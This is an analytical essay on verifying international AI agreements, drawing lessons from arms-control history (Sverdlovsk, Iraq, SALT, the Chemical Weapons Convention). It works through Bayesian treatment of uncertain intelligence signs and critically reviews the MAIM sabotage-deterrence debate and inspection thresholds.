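The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development and production of biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet government signed it while starting a large expansion of its programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, many of them within the pharmaceutical organisation Biopreparat.

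Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, describes the cover stories, known as legends, that hid the Soviet biological weapons programme. Research on a dangerous virus might be presented as vaccine development. A local official who asked why a Biopreparat institute was so secretive would hear that it was working on defence against germ warfare, which the treaty allowed. Most of the scientists and technicians didn't know the real purpose of their work.

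Outsiders had one good chance to find out about the Soviet programme after anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which was believable because the disease occurred naturally in the region and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts how an émigré newspaper reported an accident months later. American analysts went back to satellite images from that spring, found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, and concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from it.

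Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, doubted this conclusion. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The CIA's informants were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them, and an American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. American officials had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called yellow rain in South-East Asia, but investigators, including Meselson, found the accusation unsupported.

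Meselson changed his mind after Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the accident in 1992 and the authorities let a research team visit. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the compound. People from the Soviet programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

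The signs were misleading because the outbreak could plausibly have been natural and the laboratories could just as well have been making vaccines. American analysts were right about the accident but underestimated the programme, whose full scale emerged only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. One factory in Kazakhstan, which American experts first saw in 1995, could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

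Soviet officials also misread the United States, which had publicly ended its offensive programme in 1969. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) thinks the general in charge of the Soviet programme probably argued that the Americans had lied and moved the work to companies and universities. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats, and few people had the information to contradict it. This mistaken belief helped to justify the secret Soviet programme, whose full extent American analysts did not see.

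### Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect the nuclear sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come close to making a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

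The IAEA's rules focused on declared material. Inspectors checked whether any was missing, and could demand access elsewhere only in exceptional cases. Accurate accounts with nothing missing could therefore be misleading, because they showed nothing about the buildings next door. The negotiators who wrote the rules had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret facilities and report them.

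The agencies were also looking for the wrong equipment. Part of Iraq's programme used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts hadn't expected anyone to revive them. AI monitors who search only for the newest chips and the largest clusters could miss a project that relied on older equipment.

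### The mistaken finding on Iraq's weapons

The discoveries of 1991 made analysts more suspicious of Iraq, which contributed to the opposite error. In 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman say the conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had hidden its programmes well in the past, analysts weren't surprised to find little direct evidence.

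Senior American officials also treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's security, such as his palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. That agency had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam would have obstructed the inspectors even if he had no weapons to hide.

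Iraq's obstruction of inspectors should have counted for little as evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Iraq had a programme, and that it would obstruct inspectors 95 per cent of the time if it had one and 90 per cent of the time if it did not. The obstruction should then raise the analyst's estimate only to 51 per cent. An AI developer's refusal to show inspectors its code is similarly hard to interpret, because an honest developer would also want to protect its methods.

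Physical evidence misled the analysts too. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for ordinary artillery rockets, but most American intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. Analysts also believed activity at suspected chemical weapons sites had increased. The commission President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the failure reported in 2005 that American satellites had begun photographing these sites more often, which could account for some of the apparent increase.

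Coe and Vaynman believe that fully intrusive inspections would have reassured the United States and prevented the 2003 Iraq war. The last months before the invasion are evidence against this. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but American leaders were not reassured.

### What successful treaties counted

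The first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles, part of SALT I in 1972, counted launchers instead of warheads. Satellites could photograph a missile silo but couldn't show how many warheads its missile carried. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal what the agreement covered, but neither had to admit inspectors.

The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile launchers rather than warheads, which made it easy to check but left a large gap. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with new ones that carried three warheads each, adding 1,100 warheads without building a new silo. Better algorithms would open a similar gap in a treaty that counted AI chips.

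Parties to later treaties could count more because they had agreed to inspections. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors looked at the opened front end of a missile, where a soft cover let them count the objects underneath without seeing the design of the warheads.

The IAEA kept its accounts of declared nuclear material but gained wider powers after the failure in Iraq. From 1997, states could sign an Additional Protocol, under which they report more of their nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can also take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, although a state may offer an alternative if it can't give access. Baker points out that inspectors still depend mainly on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

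The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for routine and challenge inspections. Routine inspectors visit declared stockpiles and factories, and in 2023 they confirmed that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment but can't refuse the visit.

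No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the request might reveal an intelligence source or provoke a demand in return. Even when members suspected that Syria's 2013 declaration was incomplete, they relied on years of questions and visits that Syria had agreed to. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. Negotiators who want inspections of undeclared AI sites would be wise to make some of them routine or random, so that no government has to make an accusation first.

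### The hopeful reading of nuclear history

Baker is cautiously optimistic about the nuclear record. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that were barred from having them, and none acquired a bomb while still a member. North Korea left before it tested one. In about 50 years of inspections, no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under the treaty's safeguards. States that wanted to cheat built secret sites instead, and under the older rules the IAEA repeatedly missed them.

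The strongest inspection systems have had no known major failure, but this is limited evidence that they work because few states have tried to cheat them. The only country known to have pursued a weapons programme under an Additional Protocol is Iran, where inspectors found uranium particles at three suspected sites. One success is too few to estimate how often inspectors would detect a hidden programme. In 2021 the IAEA was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol had undeclared activities.

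Detecting a violation may also not be enough to save a treaty. Twenty-six years after the 1987 treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew.

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, applies these lessons to AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He expects states to object that inspections would expose secrets, cost too much and lack legal precedent. For each objection, he points to a similar burden that states accepted for nuclear weapons. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

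He also thinks states should start with a modest system that they can easily strengthen. Nuclear inspections covered only research reactors at first, then all declared facilities, and eventually undeclared ones. The Additional Protocol spread slowly because each state had to ratify it, so he recommends giving AI inspectors flexible powers from the beginning.

Baker's optimism depends on preparations that states have not completed, above all a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what they are computing. Even if states could overcome each obstacle separately, they might not accept all the burdens together. They agreed to nuclear inspections after the bombing of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and nothing involving AI has shocked them as much.

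### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear programmes leave physical traces that inspectors can detect. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that can remain after the owner has removed the machines, and Baker knows of nothing similar for AI. A developer can delete a model and its training records without leaving any such residue. Nuclear tests also shake the ground, and a worldwide network of about 300 sensors detected all six of North Korea's. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a dangerous model inside an ordinary building.

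Accounting works for uranium because nobody can copy it. If a plant receives 100 kilograms and can account for only 90, inspectors know that 10 are missing. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but not models, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same. The IAEA's guideline is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Critics think a bomb could need only a half to an eighth as much, but their figure doesn't shrink every year either. If algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall 243-fold in five years. A treaty limit on compute could become useless in the time governments often take to negotiate one.

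Lawful use is also harder to recognise with AI than with nuclear material. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bomb designers generally want about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Inspectors could not tell what a chip has been used for by measuring it.

On most of these points AI is closer to biology than to uranium. A biological weapons programme can also be hidden behind civilian work, use ordinary equipment and start from a pocket-sized sample. But biological equipment is widely available, while a single company makes most of the advanced AI chips. As long as a dangerous system still needs large numbers of those chips, AI monitors have something to count, which biological inspectors have never had.

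## What happens when a state acts on uncertain signs?

A government watching a rival's AI programme will seldom have proof of a dangerous project, but it still has to choose whether to ask questions, demand an inspection, attempt sabotage or do nothing. The right choice depends on how likely it is that such a project exists and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### How much one sign should change an estimate

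Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. For a covert project, it gives:

chance after seeing a sign = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance analysts gave beforehand that the project existed, h is how often the sign appears when there is a project, and f is how often it appears when there isn't one.

Suppose p is 5 per cent, h is 80 per cent and f is 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 rivals, 50 have a project, and 40 of those show the sign. The other 950 have no project, but 190 of them also show the sign. Of the 230 rivals that show the sign, only 40, or about 17 per cent, have a project. Most alarms are false, even though the sign is four times as common among rivals with a project, because rivals without one far outnumber them.

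A second independent sign of the same quality raises the chance to about 46 per cent, and a third to about 77 per cent. If analysts look for the first sign and don't find it, the chance falls from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, which is fairly reassuring. But if the rival hides its project well enough to cut h from 80 to 30 per cent, the chance falls only to about 4.4 per cent, so analysts who find nothing have learned very little.

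Analysts have to guess these inputs because nobody has a record of past covert AI projects from which to calculate them. After the same two signs, an analyst who first put the probability of a secret programme at 1 per cent should raise it to about 14 per cent, while one who started at 20 per cent should raise it to 80 per cent. Two honest advisers could therefore agree about all the evidence and still give a president opposite advice.

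### Counting the same sign twice

Two signs raise the chance to 46 per cent only if they are independent. If one informant talks to two allied intelligence services and both file a report, the second report adds no evidence, and the chance should stay at 17 per cent. An analyst who treated five reports from that informant as five independent signs would put the chance at 98 per cent.

Physical signs can also share a cause. A new commercial cloud campus brings chip imports, a substation and a burst of hiring together, so an observer who sees all three learns little more than that someone is building a data centre.

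Planted signs are worse, because someone who can forge one can usually forge another to match. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight could fake both a bank transfer and an intercepted message. Missing signs can also be linked. A state that hides a site's heat will probably hide its purchases too, so several searches that find nothing may provide only about as much evidence as one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

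Some strategists want states to act on such signs as a matter of policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could either dominate every other state or lose control of the AI. The paper argues that rival states would be in mortal danger either way, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead alone.

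The sabotage would escalate in steps, from secretly spoiling training runs to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. To limit the escalation, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell one another what the steps are and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that serve ordinary customers.

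The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked before retaliating, and a nuclear attack is hard to mistake. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks first because of what it thinks a rival is about to build.

The state therefore has to know that a project exists, how far it has got, and whether its owner is trying to dominate or just selling a product. Hendrycks has suggested "intelligence recursion" as a trigger, meaning thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as critical capabilities, and none of the three is visible in satellite images.

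### What the critics think states can't see

The best-known critique on this point is Jason Ross Arnold's August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that MAIM relies on chips, compute and data centres, which are poor proxies for progress. He also argues that AI could advance too quickly for a state to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days, and a spy agency could hardly collect and check a report in that time, let alone persuade a president to act on it.

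Arnold also points out that development is dispersed. When he wrote, at least a dozen American companies were building frontier models, some at several sites, as were others in Europe and China. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could still work once development becomes less centralised, but Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. His last objection is that spying can itself escalate a crisis, because the state being spied on may take it for theft or for preparation for an attack.

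MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to see it cross, and both must know where the line is. The other four are that the threatening state can carry out its threat, that it is willing to, that the damage would outweigh the rival's gain, and that the rival weighs gains against losses.

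MIRI thinks MAIM fails mainly because of its red line, automated research. This comes so late that a state would have almost no time left to respond, and developers approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A developer that only wants a better programming model also gets one that is better at AI research. Events in 2026 support MIRI's point about small steps. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but nobody could say which day the company had crossed a line.

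MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, but both carried on more slowly. If sabotage only delays a rival, a state would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and the risk of war would grow.

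In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls the objections he made with two colleagues. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. They also feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

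Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, none of which would give either side total dominance. If so, there would be no point at which an attack made sense. The sudden steepening of OpenAI's pretraining results in 2026 is some evidence against his prediction, although researchers disagree about what caused it.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) answers the critics of MAIM. On observation, it accepts that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argues that this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A game-theory model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives this argument some support. In the model's simplest version, the United States and China would both grow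 fastest by cooperating, yet they end up sabotaging each other. The reply is fair, but it leaves the observation problem unsolved. A government that has promised to attack on certain signs will also do more damage when the signs are wrong than one that has made no such promise.

They say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to intervene. That time helps only if rivals notice when the automated research begins. Developers already keep finished models to themselves for months, so much of it could pass before anyone outside knew.

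They argue that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. Courts likewise enforce laws that demand "reasonable" conduct. These examples answer the claim that deterrence always needs an exact threshold, but they don't help with the hard part of the AI case, which is finding out what happened. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, and a court establishes what someone did before it decides whether it was reasonable.

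Critics also said that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the prospect of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who would carry it out. Yet they also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A developer whose training run fails for no obvious reason may miss the warning because it blames a software fault or the wrong country.

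Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage would be useful even if it only delayed a rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects. They add that a rival that hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate would have confirmed its hostile intentions. This is the weakest part of their reply. An honest government that expected sabotage would also harden its data centres, so hardening barely distinguishes it from a hostile one. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure to make a first strike pointless. If the United States took his advice and China followed Hendrycks and Khoja, China would read a defensive measure as preparation for a bid for dominance.

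MIRI objected that MAIM is circular, since states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja see a gradual path, in which states begin with the spying and sabotage they can already manage. States would otherwise have little reason to accept inspections, but the danger would give them one. That is plausible if the first threats concern things that spies and satellites can see, such as very large data centres. Such threats would bring MAIM close to MIRI's alternative, which is to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Drawing the line there would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them.

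Some at RAND have called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence against a state seeking total power, and expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. The self-defence argument has some force if the state really is seeking dominance, but it fails if the target turns out to be a cloud computing company.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely MAIM is to happen at all. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and, if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance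 of all three happening is about 25 per cent. The figures are one person's judgement, but they show how a threat that seems logical at each step can still be unlikely to work.

### Attacking too soon or waiting too long

A state that acts on uncertain signs can attack a harmless build-up, and a state that waits can miss a real breakthrough. Suppose an attack costs A, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war, and a missed breakthrough costs M. If p is the chance that the project is real and s is the chance that an attack would stop it, attacking is worthwhile on average only when:

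p × s × M > A

Suppose a government thinks a missed breakthrough would be ten times as bad as an attack. If it is sure its sabotage would work, it should attack whenever the chance of a real project exceeds 10 per cent. The single sign in the earlier example would be enough, and about five in six of its attacks would hit harmless targets. If sabotage works only 30 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 33 per cent, so the government should wait for a second sign.

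Much of the disagreement about MAIM is about M. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this very unlikely in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its missiles at random and keep its control systems off any network. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI would therefore still be extremely hard to conquer and would have less reason to take desperate measures.

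Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that even if Fearon is right, the attack could still come, because leaders act on what they believe. Mueller adds that China might not want to attack, since it could let American companies do the pioneering work, steal the results and try to put them to better use.

A short warning time makes both errors more likely. The table shows three rules applied to the 1,000 cases from the start of this section, assuming the signs are independent.

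| Attack after | Real projects attacked (of 50) | Harmless programmes attacked (of 950) | Real projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 40 | 190 | 10 |
| Two signs | 32 | 38 | 18 |
| Three signs | About 26 | About 8 | About 24 |

A government that waited for a second sign would spare 152 harmless programmes but miss eight more real ones. Waiting helps only if the second sign arrives before the breakthrough. If the rival might be days from success, a nervous government will attack on the first sign, and a cautious one will get its confirmation too late. Each state's fear of being attacked adds to the pressure. Arnold describes a spiral in which each state expects its rival to attack if the rival believes that state is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it should attack first.

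Nuclear strategists knew this problem well. In *Arms and Influence* (quoted on the blog Isegoria), Thomas Schelling wrote that a force able to react within 15 minutes poses "an awful choice whenever we think we have warning but are not quite sure". Missiles in submarines or hardened silos eased the problem because they could survive an attack, so a president could wait and see. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on that history and argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. A country that could absorb a rival's breakthrough or a surprise attack wouldn't have to act on the first sign.

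Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks states are most likely to miscalculate while nobody knows how close a rival is. Kreps would rather shorten that period, and so argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. But Miles Brundage argues that racing already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Openness would help with uncertain signs, but it is hard to see why a faster race would make states more open.

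### Iklé's question

Even a correct alarm achieves nothing if nobody responds to it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), and in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". A government thinking of cheating considers how others will respond if they catch it, and it may conclude that it can discourage that response, avoid it or put up with it.

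Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises the possible responses. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He expected economic sanctions to fade, since the injured country would often have other business with the cheat that it cared about more. In a restorative military response, the injured country returns to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming the tests it had given up. This hardly deters cheating, because a country gains if it escapes detection and loses nothing if it is caught. A punitive military response leaves the cheat worse off, but it also means higher military spending for the injured country and a sharper arms race.

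Iklé's point can be put in a formula. If q is the chance that others both detect the cheating and punish it, G is the gain from getting away with it and P is the loss from punishment, cheating doesn't pay when:

q × P > (1 − q) × G

If monitors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret project but governments would punish a detected project only 20 per cent of the time, the chance of punishment, q, is 18 per cent. The punishment must then be more than four and a half times the gain to deter the project. If monitors have only a 30 per cent chance of detecting it but governments would punish it 90 per cent of the time, q rises to 27 per cent and a punishment of about 2.7 times the gain is enough. Negotiators who focus only on better sensors may therefore achieve less than they would by making governments more likely to punish what the sensors detect.

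The accuser also has to convince other governments. Iklé thought the public would need evidence that seemed authoritative and impartial, and Roberts shows how often the United States has failed to provide it. Many allies disbelieved its "yellow rain" accusations in the 1980s. After American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, the Clinton administration couldn't persuade its critics that the factory had been involved in making weapons. Roberts adds that allies sometimes prefer to dispute the evidence because accepting it would oblige them to act. Evidence of forbidden AI research would be especially risky to publish, since it could expose a spy or teach other states the forbidden method.

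### Inspecting before punishing

The simplest way to reduce mistakes is to require less evidence for an inspection than for a punishment. Inspecting a harmless site costs some money and reveals some secrets, while attacking one could start a war. Suppose inspectors visit all 230 rivals that show the first sign, and that they recognise 90 per cent of real projects and wrongly condemn 1 per cent of harmless programmes. They would find 36 real projects and make about two false accusations. A state that attacked after two signs would hit 32 real projects and 38 harmless programmes. The figures for the inspectors are invented, and perhaps generous given how immature the tools are, but even much worse inspectors would make far fewer mistakes than such a state.

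Governments should agree on these levels before a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* points out that deciding whether a party has kept its word is a political judgement. Leaders who make that judgement in a hurry may set the standard of proof to suit what they already want to do. Governments also need to decide how large a violation must be to matter. A 1985 study from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, noted that total certainty is unobtainable and raised the question of what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. For example, a few hundred undeclared chips might justify a letter, while a few hundred thousand might justify a demand for immediate access.

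Before taking any step stronger than an inspection, states could require several signs from different kinds of source, to guard against forged and repeated reports. But gathering these signs takes time, and requiring them gives a careful cheat more chances to escape, as the last column of the table shows.

Each sign would be more informative if states agreed to announce large chip purchases and new data centres in advance. Suppose these notifications cut the share of harmless programmes that show an unexplained sign from 20 to 5 per cent. A single unexplained sign would then raise the chance of a covert project from 5 to about 46 per cent, as much as two signs do without notifications. A state with a covert project could announce a false purpose, so inspectors would have to check some of the announcements. Washington and Beijing could use the AI incident channel they set up in September 2026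 for such messages, but neither government has promised to send any.

Mazarr would also have the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but thinks the promises would provide a basis for later measures.

MIRI's technical governance team takes a harder line in defending its draft treaty to halt superintelligence development. It concedes that monitors would miss some chips, and one member guesses they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The team still expects the treaty to deter cheating, because the signatories would punish a cheat with anything from sanctions to destroying its AI infrastructure. In the formula, a large P and a strong will to punish would make up for imperfect detection.

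The argument works best if leaders share MIRI's belief that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They would then see little to gain from building it in secret, so even a modest risk of punishment would deter them. But a leader who expected to control superintelligence and rule the world would see an enormous gain, and might also expect to be beyond punishment by the time anyone found out. The treaty would have to deter that leader as well, which would depend much more on catching the project early.

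Harsh punishment also makes false alarms more harmful. MIRI imagines governments telling a suspect that they will destroy its means of building superintelligence unless it can prove that it isn't trying to. No search can fully prove that, and Iraq, which had no weapons to reveal, failed to satisfy a similar demand in 2003. Even the two-stage procedure above would wrongly condemn about two harmless programmes in every thousand cases, and under MIRI's treaty their owners could lose their data centres.
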